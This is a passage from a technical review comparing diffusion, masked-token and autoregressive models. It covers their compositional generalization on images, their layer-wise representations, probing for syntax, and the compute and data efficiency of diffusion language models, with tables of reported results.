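The choice of training combinations also matters. In another experiment, the only small shape in the training set was a triangle, and the model drew small triangles instead of small circles. After fine-tuning on the missing small circles, the model learned to draw them but forgot other things it had learned.

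### From diffusion to masked tokens, one change at a time

Okawa and colleagues tested only diffusion models. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) compared DiT, a diffusion model, with MaskGIT. MaskGIT turns an image into a grid of discrete tokens and then works much like a masked diffusion model for text. During generation, it first fills in the tokens with the highest predicted probability.

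DiT and MaskGIT differ in several ways at once, so Farid and colleagues added two existing models that lie between them:

| Model | What it restores | Output for each position | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | a noisy image | continuous | diffusion |
| MAR | masked positions | continuous | diffusion |
| GIVT | masked positions | continuous | likelihood under a mixture of Gaussians |
| MaskGIT | masked positions | one of a fixed set of tokens | likelihood of the correct token |

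All four models work on compressed images produced by a separate network, the tokenizer. Farid and colleagues first checked whether the tokenizer was responsible for any difference. DiT recombined attributes about equally well with a tokenizer trained to produce discrete codes and one trained to produce continuous ones, so they used the discrete kind for all four models. MaskGIT received the codes, and the others received the continuous vectors that the tokenizer rounds to get those codes.

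The main test used Okawa and colleagues' eight combinations. The models trained on four of them, with 1,500 images of each. An image counted as correct only if the probes found all three requested attributes. DiT drew the small blue triangle correctly 96.9% of the time, and MaskGIT 0.7% of the time. A generator that picked each attribute at random would succeed 12.5% of the time, so MaskGIT's errors were systematic. MaskGIT scored 85.6% on the combinations it had seen, so poor image quality can't explain the gap.

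The two intermediate models narrow down the cause. Like MaskGIT, MAR restores masked positions, but it recombined attributes well, so masking isn't the problem. GIVT has no diffusion loss, yet it did only somewhat worse than MAR. MaskGIT, which chooses among discrete tokens instead of outputting a continuous vector, did much worse than GIVT. Farid and colleagues conclude that good recombination depends on continuous outputs.

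This result does not match the division between denoising and next-token prediction. MaskGIT fails the test even though it learns by restoring corrupted data, and GIVT passes it without a diffusion loss.

Both intermediate models still fill in masked positions, so Farid and colleagues also trained two models that generate the image in a fixed order, one position at a time. One predicts discrete tokens, as a language model does, and the other predicts a mixture of Gaussians. The accuracies, in percent, were:

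| Model | Outputs | Seen combinations | One change away | Two changes away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | continuous | 97.3 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| Autoregressive | continuous | 90.2 | 64.1 | 46.9 |
| Autoregressive | categorical | 86.7 | 38.5 | 6.2 |
| MaskGIT | categorical | 85.6 | 52.4 | 0.7 |

Continuous outputs helped the autoregressive model a great deal on new combinations, although both versions did about equally well on those they had seen. But the better version still scored 50 points below DiT on the small blue triangle, so continuous outputs can't fully explain DiT's advantage. Farid and colleagues point out that generating in a fixed order often suits images poorly. With categorical outputs, neither way of generating was clearly better. MaskGIT did better one change away, and the autoregressive model did slightly better two changes away.

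MaskGIT failed on the small blue triangle at every learning rate, depth, batch size and training length the researchers tried, so careless training was not the cause. Filling in positions in random order, instead of highest-confidence positions first, lowered its average on new combinations from 39.5% to 28.8%.

### Does the result hold beyond simple shapes?

The accuracy two changes away was measured on only one combination, the small blue triangle, so results on other data matter. Farid and colleagues repeated the comparison on Shapes3D, a collection of rendered objects, using ten colors, three shapes and eight sizes. They split each attribute's values into common and rare groups, and withheld objects with two or three rare values. That left 190 of the 240 combinations for training. DiT scored 100% on every group. MaskGIT scored between 59% and 79% on objects with two rare values and 30%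 on objects with three. It failed less severely than on the eight simple shapes, perhaps because it had seen many more combinations.

The evidence from photographs is weaker. For celebrity photographs, the attributes were gender, hair color and smiling. The researchers checked whether the real face most similar to each generated one had the requested attributes. DiT passed this test for 27 of 100 images and MaskGIT for 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers looked at the five most similar faces instead of one, the difference was larger (36% for DiT against 16% for MaskGIT).

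On videos of driving in Tokyo, the withheld combinations were right turns by day and left turns by night. The models received no labels and had to continue a few real frames. The continuous model's videos most resembled real videos of the correct combination 47% and 43% of the time, compared with 18% and 14% for the categorical model and 17% for chance. But the categorical model was also much worse on combinations it had seen. Its Fréchet video distance, a measure of how far generated videos are from real ones, was 2,321, compared with 730 for the continuous model. Some of the gap on new combinations probably reflects this general weakness.

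No one appears to have published an independent replication. The closest outside comparison is *Fluid* (2024), which tested autoregressive image models with discrete and continuous tokens, in both fixed and random order. The models with continuous tokens and random order produced the best images and followed prompts best, while those with discrete tokens and a fixed order stopped improving at about a billion parameters. This fits the findings of Farid and colleagues, but *Fluid* measured prompt following on a general benchmark without removing the benchmark's combinations from the training data.

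### Why might continuous outputs help?

The two kinds of output treat near misses differently. For a position $i$ whose correct token is $k_i$, MaskGIT's loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(k_i \mid \text{visible tokens, label}).$$

It depends only on the probability of the correct token. If the model puts the rest of the probability on a token for almost the same color, the loss is no lower than if it puts it on a token for a completely different one. GIVT predicts the weights $\pi_j$, means $\mu_j$ and covariances $\Sigma_j$ of several Gaussians, and its loss for the true vector $z_i$ is

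$$-\log \sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(z_i;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j).$$

For a one-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a true value of 0.8, predicting 0.7 gives a loss 0.5 higher than a perfect prediction, and predicting 0.2 gives a loss 18 higher. The loss itself therefore reflects which outputs are similar, whereas a categorical model has to learn this from the data.

Smooth outputs also make one way of recombining attributes easy. Suppose that each attribute adds its own contribution to the network's output $f$. For large shapes, it follows that

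$$f(\text{triangle, blue}) = f(\text{triangle, red}) + f(\text{circle, blue}) - f(\text{circle, red}).$$

All three terms on the right occur in training, so they determine the missing one. Farid and colleagues cite several theorems that extend this idea to more general smooth functions. They acknowledge that the theorems don't exactly match their models and don't rule out recombination in categorical models. They speculate that a loss that strongly rewards the right category can mix up attributes inside the network, even when the label states them separately.

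One can apply the same arithmetic to categorical outputs. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) takes a rule for combining diffusion models and applies it to the next-token probabilities of autoregressive models. *Controllable Image Generation with Composed Parallel Token Prediction* (2026) combines attributes during sampling in an image model that uses discrete tokens. In both cases the designer imposes the rule, whereas MaskGIT would have had to learn one. So recombination is possible with categorical outputs, but the usual training may not lead to it.

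Imposing the rule doesn't always work for continuous models either. For diffusion models, one multiplies and divides probabilities:

$$P(x) \propto \frac{P_{\text{red triangle}}(x)\; P_{\text{blue circle}}(x)}{P_{\text{red circle}}(x)}.$$

If shape and color affect separate aspects of the image, $P$ is the distribution of blue triangles. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum of scores, the directions that a diffusion sampler follows. But *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems. First, the sum is exact only for clean images, because adding noise breaks the relation. For example, averaging the scores of two Gaussians with variances of 0.1 and 10 should give a variance of about 0.2, but the simple method gives 1. Better samplers can correct this error. Second, the model has to estimate scores for blue triangles, which look like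 nothing in its training data. Soiffer and colleagues found that this estimation error often dominates, and conjecture that in some settings no sampling method can efficiently overcome it.

Another possible explanation for MaskGIT's failure is that discrete tokens contain less information. *Autoregressive Image Generation with Masked Bit Modeling* attributes the usual gap in image quality between discrete and continuous methods mainly to the number of bits in the compressed image, and finds that larger sets of tokens close it. In Farid and colleagues' main experiments, the continuous models did have more information because they used the vectors from before rounding. But on simulated videos of colliding objects, DiT received only the discrete codes, converted back into vectors, and still recombined attributes much better than MaskGIT. Lost information is therefore a less likely explanation,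 although comparing MaskGIT models with different token set sizes would test it more directly.

Discreteness can even help in another part of a system. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) trained neural networks to send each other messages about physical properties. Discrete messages separated the properties more cleanly than continuous ones (a selectivity of 0.81 against 0.72) and made training more stable. The discrete messages were an internal bottleneck, not the target of the loss, so this result doesn't contradict Farid and colleagues, who also found no harm from a discrete tokenizer.

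### Incomplete labels can cancel the advantage

In the main experiments, the label stated every attribute of the image. Captions of real images are vaguer and leave things out. To imitate this, Farid and colleagues replaced the labels with text descriptions, which CLIP converted into vectors, and in some runs they omitted attributes from the training descriptions. The accuracies, in percent, were:

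| Model | Labels in training | Seen combinations | One change away | Two changes away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | all attributes | 97.3 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| DiT | text | 74.2 | 71.4 | 48.4 |
| DiT | text with omissions | 76.6 | 62.5 | 1.6 |
| MaskGIT | all attributes | 85.6 | 52.4 | 0.7 |
| MaskGIT | text | 84.1 | 52.0 | 1.6 |
| MaskGIT | text with omissions | 85.2 | 19.9 | 0.3 |

With omissions, DiT drew the small blue triangle about as rarely as MaskGIT did. The omissions barely changed DiT's accuracy on combinations it had seen, so an ordinary test would not reveal the damage.

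A likely reason is that omitting attributes trains the model to infer them from the ones that remain. Every triangle in the training set is large and red, so when a description mentions only a triangle, the model can lower its loss by learning that triangles are red. It then has to ignore that association when asked for a blue triangle. In a similar experiment that randomly removed attributes from labels, DiT tended to draw large red triangles when asked for large blue ones.

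DiT recombined attributes reliably when its labels gave exact values for color and size, but less reliably when they gave only two categories for each. So the advantage of continuous models depends on exact labels, which few real data sets have, although real data sets contain many more combinations to learn from.

### Adding a continuous loss to MaskGIT

If the categorical loss is the problem, adding a continuous one should help. Farid and colleagues added JEPA-style latent prediction to MaskGIT's training. The extra loss clearly improved MaskGIT's images of new combinations, especially those two changes away from the training combinations, but MaskGIT still did worse than the continuous models. On the simulated videos, accuracy on the hardest combination was 26% to 28% when they applied the loss to one layer and up to 56% when they applied it to three. The theory of latent prediction on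 random grammars addresses a separate question, how much data a model needs to learn a deep tree.

The researchers then looked for neurons that were important for only one attribute and switched them off. In the model with the extra loss, switching off the color neurons lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points on combinations that differed in color and by 5 points on those that differed in shape. Switching off the shape neurons lowered accuracy by 6 and 41 points, respectively. In ordinary MaskGIT, all four drops were between 14 and 18 points. Because the experiment disrupted the representation and measured the effect on the output, it is better evidence than a correlation, and it supports the idea that MaskGIT fails because it stores the attributes together.

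A small language experiment had a similar result. Farid and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 on arithmetic puzzles with playing cards. Each training puzzle used one of two special rules, and each test puzzle used both. The model solved 4.9% of the test puzzles when it reasoned in words and 12.3% with COCONUT, which uses continuous activations as the intermediate reasoning steps. The researchers call this result preliminary. Their experiment also compares two ways of reasoning, while the image experiments compare two kinds of training target.

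The image results aren't evidence that masked diffusion is better than next-token prediction for text. Both kinds of language model predict discrete tokens, so a masked diffusion model such as LLaDA is more like MaskGIT than DiT. Text models can also use diffusion with Gaussian noise, but in Aharoni and Pfister's experiments it predicted English letters less well than masking did.

### Where continuous models fail too

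DiT's near-perfect scores come from single objects with few attributes. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion transformers on a wider range of simple drawings and found that success depends on how many combinations the training set includes. Every run used about 15,000 images. When each shape had appeared in two colors on average, the model drew new pairings of shape and color correctly about 40% of the time. When each shape had appeared in at least six colors, it always drew them correctly. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) also conclude, in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, that the diversity of the data matters more than the amount.

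Some pairs of attributes remained difficult. When the model had to draw a given number of a given shape, it got the shape right in only 10% of new combinations and the number right in 46%, even after training on three-quarters of all combinations. Most of these images contained touching shapes, which the automatic scoring counted as one object.

Attributes can also interfere with each other. After training on position and size together, the model drew new combinations almost perfectly. But when Sethi and colleagues requested a position outside the training range, size accuracy fell to 9%, even though the requested sizes were familiar. A model that stored the two attributes entirely separately would have misplaced the circle but drawn it at the right size.

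*When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier tests were too easy because they used single objects and continuous values such as exact colors. Its scenes usually contained several objects, and each label named one of ten categories per attribute. In one task, the model had to draw a sphere and a cube in given colors. The researchers withheld up to 80 of the 100 color combinations from training, and the more they withheld, the worse the model did on the new ones. Assigning colors to the right objects was the easiest task, and placing one object in a given direction from another was the hardest. When asked for two everyday objects it had never seen together, the model often drew only one.

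Neither study tested a categorical model, so we can't tell from them whether MaskGIT would do even worse. But they show that continuous outputs aren't enough for recombination when scenes contain several objects or the training set covers few combinations.

### Combining attributes is not the same as learning a hierarchy

In all of these tests, the labels already identify the parts. Each label specifies an image's shape, color and size, and the network learns what each value looks like. On a random grammar, the network has to discover the latents itself, because no label indicates that ab and ca both stand for A.

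*Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) uses the term *feature-combination generalization* for cases where the objects and their relations stay fixed and only their features vary. Shape, color and size are such features, and none is nested inside another. Research on language has long included harder cases. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) studies COGS, a benchmark that tests familiar words in new grammatical roles, new combinations of familiar structures, and sentences with deeper nesting than in the training set. The image tests resemble the first two of these more than the third.

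Freely combining everything it has seen can also help a model on one kind of test and hurt it on the other. A model that did this would get a perfect score on Farid and colleagues' test, where any shape can have any color, but it would produce invalid strings like ccbb in the four-token grammar. To learn a hierarchy, a model has to learn which new combinations the higher rules allow and which they forbid.

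A model with categorical outputs can still learn a nested hierarchy. The autoregressive transformers that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on deep grammars learned those grammars well, even though they output discrete tokens, the same type of output that made MaskGIT fail to draw a small blue triangle.

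## Do trained diffusion and autoregressive language models represent text differently?

Researchers can swap synonyms in data generated by a random grammar and see which layers of a network respond. This is much harder with a large language model, because nobody has a list of the latents behind English text. Most comparisons of trained models instead measure how activations change from one layer to the next, which is only loosely connected to hierarchy.

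### How quickly activations change

Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, examined three transformers with 7 to 8 billion parameters. LLaDA was a masked diffusion model from the start, and Qwen2.5 is autoregressive. Dream began as a copy of Qwen2.5 and then received diffusion training. In all three, each layer adds an update to a running vector for every token. If $h_\ell^{(i)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$, the similarity between successive layers is

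$$\mathrm{sim}\big(h_\ell^{(i)}, h_{\ell+1}^{(i)}\big) = \frac{h_\ell^{(i)} \cdot h_{\ell+1}^{(i)}}{\|h_\ell^{(i)}\|\,\|h_{\ell+1}^{(i)}\|}.$$

A value of 1 means the layer left the vector's direction unchanged. In LLaDA, the average similarity stays above 0.95 through the first 13 of 32 layers and is lowest in the last eight. Qwen2.5 and Dream have no such plateau. Their similarity dips as early as layers 2 to 6, and the two models' curves stay close together across all layers.

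Goel and colleagues also compared the activations of neighboring tokens within the same layer. These are similar in the first half of LLaDA, but in Qwen2.5 and Dream they change considerably from one token to the next at every depth. The researchers conclude that diffusion training produces more global representations, which combine information from the whole text, while autoregressive training produces local ones dominated by the most recent tokens.

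Similar activations at neighboring positions are weak evidence for this. Two masked positions start from the same input vector, so their activations could look alike in early layers even if those layers had not combined any information across positions. Masks can't be the whole explanation, because Dream's input also contains masks. A more direct test would replace a distant word and measure how much the activations change.

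### What happens when layers are missing

If a layer barely changes its input, the model may not need it. Goel and colleagues tested this by skipping the layers with the highest similarity, but never two in a row. They measured performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on three other benchmarks of mathematics and programming. The table gives the percentage of its original score that each model kept:

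| Model | GSM8K, 2 skipped | GSM8K, 4 skipped | GSM8K, 6 skipped | All four, 2 skipped | All four, 4 skipped | All four, 6 skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA Instruct | 95 | 94 | 94 | 102 | 93 | 92 |
| Dream Base | 101 | 68 | 22 | 78 | 65 | 17 |
| Dream Instruct | 91 | 18 | 4 | 85 | 29 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 82 | 42 | 6 | 85 | 43 | 5 |

LLaDA is clearly the most robust to skipped layers. It lost little performance with 19% of its layers skipped, while Qwen2.5 lost more than half with 14% skipped. The gap therefore can't be explained by Qwen2.5 having only 28 layers, which makes each skipped layer a larger share of the network. The similarity measure was also useful for choosing which layers to skip. LLaDA kept 94% of its GSM8K score and 83% of its score on the programming benchmark HumanEval when six layers were chosen by similarity, but only 77% and 36% when six were chosen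 at random.

Decoding may account for part of the difference. When missing layers make some predictions unreliable, a diffusion model, unlike an autoregressive one, can fill those positions last.

### Is diffusion training the cause?

Goel and colleagues attribute LLaDA's redundancy to its training objective, but LLaDA and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, depth and decoding. Dream has the same architecture as Qwen2.5 and was initialized from Qwen2.5's weights, and diffusion training barely changed its similarity profile. The researchers take this as evidence that the effects of autoregressive training persist. It could equally mean that LLaDA's plateau comes from something other than its training objective. LLaDA was the only diffusion model of this size trained from scratch that the researchers knew of.

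They also suggest that diffusion training made Dream somewhat more robust, because Dream Base declines more slowly than Qwen2.5. However, their Qwen2.5 model was instruction-tuned. Dream Instruct, the closer match, did worse than Qwen2.5 on all four benchmarks when four layers were skipped. The apparent benefit of diffusion training may therefore come from comparing a base model with an instruction-tuned one.

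An unchanged average can also hide changes in how a model solves particular tasks. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, estimated how much each internal connection contributed to a model's answers and compared the 1,000 most important connections in Qwen2.5 and Dream. When the task was to identify who receives an object in a short story, which a model can work out from the preceding text, the two models shared 19% of the connections important in either one. On Countdown, where a calculation has to reach a target number, they shared less than 1%. The average depth of the important computation, weighted by contribution, moved from layer 16.5 in Qwen2.5 to layer 4.8 in Dream. LLaMA-2 and a diffusion model made from it showed a similar shift on Countdown, from layer 17.1 to 5.3.

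Dream therefore resembles Qwen2.5 less than the similarity curves suggest, at least on tasks where the answer depends on the whole sequence. Dream's early layers are also important for these tasks, so diffusion training doesn't seem to make early layers redundant in general. Kong and colleagues note that the conversion changed the training data and optimization as well as the objective, so their results don't isolate the effect of denoising either.

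### Redundant layers are not a hierarchy

Goel and colleagues describe LLaDA's pattern of redundant early layers followed by active refinement as more *hierarchical* than Qwen2.5's. Here, "hierarchical" describes how a network divides work among its layers. The theory of random grammars concerns a different kind of hierarchy, in which small parts of the data form larger ones, and a network could have either kind without the other.

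If anything, a network is unlikely to build a tree across a run of layers with similar activations. Suppose a network reads cabb and replaces the pair ca with a code for the latent A. The layer that does this has to change the activations, and a deeper grammar requires such a change at every level. A network that only copied its input from layer to layer would have a similarity of 1 between layers without computing any latents.

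High similarity doesn't rule out latents, however. A layer could add an update at right angles to the existing vector and a third as long, and the similarity would still be about 0.95. An update of that size may have plenty of room to store a latent. Thirteen updates of this kind, each at right angles to everything before it, would reduce the similarity between the first vector and the last to about 0.5. The measure therefore can't show whether a network has grouped synonyms. Goel and colleagues call it a "first-order probe" that does not characterize the information in the activations.

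The skipping test has the same limitation. It shows that LLaDA can do without certain layers on certain benchmarks, but a network deeper than its task requires would have spare layers whether or not its data had a tree structure.

### Features inside diffusion models

To find out what activations contain, researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding together a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called a *feature*, and the hope is that it corresponds to something people can recognize. For an activation vector $x$, the autoencoder computes

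$$h = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D,$$

where $W_E$, $W_D$, $b_E$ and $b_D$ are learned, and TopK sets all but the $K$ largest entries to zero.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, trained autoencoders with about 16,000 features on Dream and LLaDA, and on Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3 for comparison. They then replaced the activations of one layer with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and measured the change in the model's loss:

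$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}(x \leftarrow \hat{x}) - \mathcal{L}(x).$$

Using the autoencoder's reconstruction lowered the loss in some early layers of Dream and LLaDA. This is unexpected because a reconstruction loses information, and in the autoregressive models the loss generally rose. One possible explanation is that these early layers carry details that interfere with predicting masked tokens, and the autoencoder filters some of them out. The experiment doesn't establish this, and the two kinds of model also had different tasks, since Dream and LLaDA predicted masked tokens while the autoregressive models predicted next tokens. The effect isn't simply another sign of LLaDA's plateau, because Dream shows the effect without the plateau.

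To label the features, Wang and colleagues had a language model describe the text that activated each one, then tested whether a judge could use the description to predict which other passages would activate it. One feature responded to the letters "ht", another to single-letter variables in mathematical formulas, and a third to the Internet of Things. Some descriptions failed this test. For a feature described as detecting the letter "e", the judge selected all 14 test passages, but only four had activated it. These examples show that diffusion models contain recognizable features, from letters to topics, but none of the examples is a feature for phrases or clauses, and the study didn't test for syntax. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) also trained sparse autoencoders on diffusion models, including LLaDA and Dream, and studied at which layers and steps a token's identity is settled.

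Wang and colleagues did find one difference that matters for syntax. When Dream filled in its most confident positions first, the features in its deep layers kept changing after it had chosen the token at a position. This can't happen in an ordinary autoregressive model, where a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "the complex houses", the activations at "houses" stay the same even if the next words show that it is a verb. An autoregressive model has to store the corrected reading at a later token, whereas a diffusion model can update the activations at "houses".

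### Evidence about grammar

In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) used linear classifiers to read information from LLaDA's last layer while it filled in masked words in Wikipedia passages. At the end of denoising, the classifiers identified a word's part of speech 60.2% of the time, its broad category of meaning 62.3% of the time and the exact word 15.5% of the time. Words with the same part of speech can often replace one another, so identifying part of speech is a little like finding the lowest latents of a grammar. But identifying the exact word was a much harder task, because the classifier had to choose among about 3,400 words instead of a few categories, and a third of the test words never appeared in its training data. Lu didn't examine larger phrases or an autoregressive model.

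There is much more research on older language models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) analyzed 147 studies that tried to read syntactic information from activations. It found no detectable difference between left-to-right models and others: left-to-right models scored 0.018 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.03. However, the studies didn't match the models' training, and the comparison group was probably mainly masked models such as BERT rather than diffusion models.

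Another test, BLiMP, measures how often a model picks the grammatical sentence from pairs such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) lists scores for models trained on the same 100 million words. A masked diffusion model scored 77% and GPT-2 scored 75%. The diffusion model comes from *Masked Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Informed Training* (Kosmopoulou, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025), where scores in one setup had a standard deviation of 1.35 percentage points across random seeds, so a two-point gap is small. A related model trained on both masked and next-token prediction scored 80.5%.

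These scores may underestimate diffusion models because Kosmopoulou and colleagues scored sentences by hiding one word at a time, which tests only the final stage of denoising. The models also differ in architecture, and even models that make the same choices could represent the sentences differently.

### The experiment that is missing

No one appears to have published a synonym-swap test or a phrase-structure probe on diffusion and autoregressive language models with matched training. For a synonym-swap test, researchers could again train two transformers on the same strings from a random grammar, identical except that one is autoregressive and the other is a masked diffusion model. They would then swap synonyms at each level of the grammar and measure every layer's synonymic sensitivity, as researchers have already done separately for each kind of network.

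A fair comparison would use only activations to the right of the exchanged tokens. In an autoregressive model, activations to the left can't change, so including them would make the model look less sensitive than it is. In the four-token grammar, this means comparing activations at the third token when the string starts with ca and when it starts with ab. The diffusion model's input should include at least one masked token, since a complete string leaves nothing to predict. The models should also be compared at several training set sizes and at similar levels of accuracy, so that a better-trained model isn't mistaken for one with a better objective. If the diffusion model became insensitive to high-level synonyms with fewer training examples than the autoregressive model, this would be direct evidence that denoising helps it learn the hierarchy.

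For English, researchers could use the method of *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022), which tests whether activations reveal the smallest phrase containing two given words. In "the old dog slept", the smallest phrase containing "the" and "dog" is the noun phrase "the old dog", while for "dog" and "slept" it is the whole sentence. *H-Probes* (2026) looks for directions in the activations that encode depth and distance in a tree. A linear probe is reasonable here because Allen-Zhu and Li used one to find latents, and *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) proves that transformers can store parses in linear subspaces.

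A probe may rely on what words mean instead of how they fit together, so the sentences should include nonsense words, as in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021). With one of the two probes in that study, GPT-2 scored below a simple baseline, while BERT still beat it by 20.4 percentage points in some cases. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that probe results didn't explain how well models did on tests of syntax. Researchers should therefore also remove the directions a probe finds and check whether the model makes more grammatical errors.

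Suitable models already exist for the English version. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one model of each kind on the same 50 million tokens of simple stories for the same number of steps, and released both. The autoregressive model began to overfit by step 14,000, while the diffusion model was still improving at step 20,000, so comparing only the final versions could be misleading.

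## Do diffusion language models learn more from the same text?

A model that makes better use of the dependencies in text should need less text to reach the same accuracy. Researchers can measure this on random grammars by counting the examples a model needs to learn each level of the tree. For real text they have only the overall loss and benchmark scores, but they have compared diffusion and autoregressive models at much larger scale.

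Whether diffusion or autoregressive models do better depends on whether text or computation is scarce. With unlimited fresh text, autoregressive models clearly reach a lower loss for a given amount of computation. When text is limited and models have to read it many times, the relevant measure is the lowest loss they ever reach. Diffusion models did better on this measure in the first large comparisons, though later experiments have raised doubts about why.

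### The 16-fold gap on fresh text

*Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most cited estimate for fresh text. They trained diffusion and autoregressive transformers on a collection of 627 billion tokens, more than any of the models could use up. For each computing budget $C \approx 6ND$, they varied the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$, and recorded the lowest loss on unseen text. Both kinds of model improved at about the same rate as the budget grew, but the diffusion models needed about 16 times as much computation to reach the same loss. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reproduces this figure, and reports a factor of about 14 when the training loss varies less from sample to sample.

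In these experiments, models given more computation also trained on more text. At a given budget, the best diffusion model had about half as many parameters as the best autoregressive model, so it trained on about twice as many tokens. If the best size grows roughly as the square root of the budget, a diffusion model with 16 times the computation is twice as large as its autoregressive counterpart and trains on eight times as much text. By this measure, diffusion models learn less from each new token.

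### How much of the gap comes from the scoring?

The estimate compares the exact loss of autoregressive models with an upper bound on the loss of diffusion models. The bound averages over random orders of filling in positions, whereas diffusion models usually fill in their most confident position first.

Suppose an imperfect diffusion model gives the string cabb its correct probability of 1/24 in half of the generation orders, but only 1/48 in the other half. The bound is the average of $\log 24$ and $\log 48$, which is 3.52. If the model generates in random order, it produces cabb with probability 1/32, so its actual loss on the string is 3.47. If it always uses one of the better orders, its loss is 3.18.

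Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, scored diffusion models by their exact likelihood of generating a text when they always reveal the most confident position next. The tokens already revealed determine which position comes next, so each string has exactly one order, and multiplying the probabilities along that order gives the string's probability. They trained about 1,700 models on the same text collection Nie and colleagues used. For the standard masked diffusion model, the compute gap with autoregressive models was 17.8x when measured with the likelihood bound and 12.8x with the exact likelihood.

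They also tested two newer designs. *Block diffusion* divides the text into short blocks, generates the blocks from left to right, and uses diffusion only within each block. The second design also splits the network into an encoder, which reads the finished text, and a decoder, which fills in the current block. The table shows how many times more computation each model needed than an autoregressive one:

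| Diffusion model | Scored by the bound | Scored exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text at once | 17.8 | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 16.5 | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, encoder and decoder | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 8 tokens, encoder and decoder | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4 tokens, encoder and decoder | 4.2 | 3.0 |

These figures make diffusion models look much more efficient to train, but they aren't evidence that a model learns more structure by denoising. Much of the improvement comes from using smaller blocks, which makes the model more autoregressive. With blocks of one token, it would generate strictly from left to right. Wang and colleagues also conclude that some left-to-right bias helps a model learn language.

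The study's main weakness is that every model used the same random seed, learning rate and batch size. However, when the researchers tripled the largest budget, the gap between the autoregressive model and two of the encoder-decoder models was almost exactly as predicted. The models' ranking on eight benchmarks also broadly matched their ranking by likelihood.

### Why learning from random masks is slow

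A masked diffusion model has to predict tokens in every possible order, but the number of orders does not seem to be the main reason it learns slowly. *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three autoregressive models. One read sentences from left to right, one always used the same shuffled order, and one used a new random order each time. The model with a single shuffled order had only one set of predictions to learn, yet it ended up no better than the model with random orders, and both were far behind the left-to-right model.

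The researchers conclude that the main problem is *locality*. As in random grammars, a word depends mostly on the words near it, and a shuffled order often hides those neighbors when the model predicts the word.

Because of locality, many masked examples teach the model little. When all the tokens are masked, the best prediction is to give each word a probability equal to its overall frequency. The diffusion model reached the corresponding loss of 7.02 within the first 10,000 of a million training steps. After that, heavily masked sentences yielded almost no improvement.

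In lightly masked sentences, the problem is instead that most visible tokens are too far from the gap to matter. Hong and colleagues measured how the gradient for one hidden token changed when they hid eight more. The new gradient had a cosine similarity to the old one of only 0.11 when the eight were within four positions of the token, compared with 0.94 when they were anywhere within 128 positions. Training more often on sentences with a medium number of masks let the model reach the same loss up to four times faster.

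### Many passes over limited text

We can't tell from the 16-fold estimate whether diffusion models need more computation or more text, because both increased together. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues separated the two by fixing the amount of text. They trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models, with between 7 million and 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens, making up to 800 passes over the text.

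With 100 million tokens and the best settings for a single pass, the autoregressive model had a much lower loss than the diffusion model, 7.07 against 10.65. But the best autoregressive model reached its lowest loss, 3.71, after 50 passes and overfitted with more, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and showed no sign of overfitting. The diffusion model's reported loss is an upper bound on its true loss, so its actual advantage could be larger but not smaller.

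To describe how repetition loses value, the researchers used an existing formula for the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as $E$ passes over $U$ tokens:

$$D' = U + U R\left(1 - e^{-(E-1)/R}\right).$$

The constant $R$ indicates how many repetitions a model can use before the benefit fades. The fitted values were about 31 for autoregressive models and 494 for diffusion models. According to the formula, 100 passes are worth 31 times as much fresh text as one pass for an autoregressive model, and 91 times as much for a diffusion model. (The fit for autoregressive models was noticeably worse, so the first number is less certain.)

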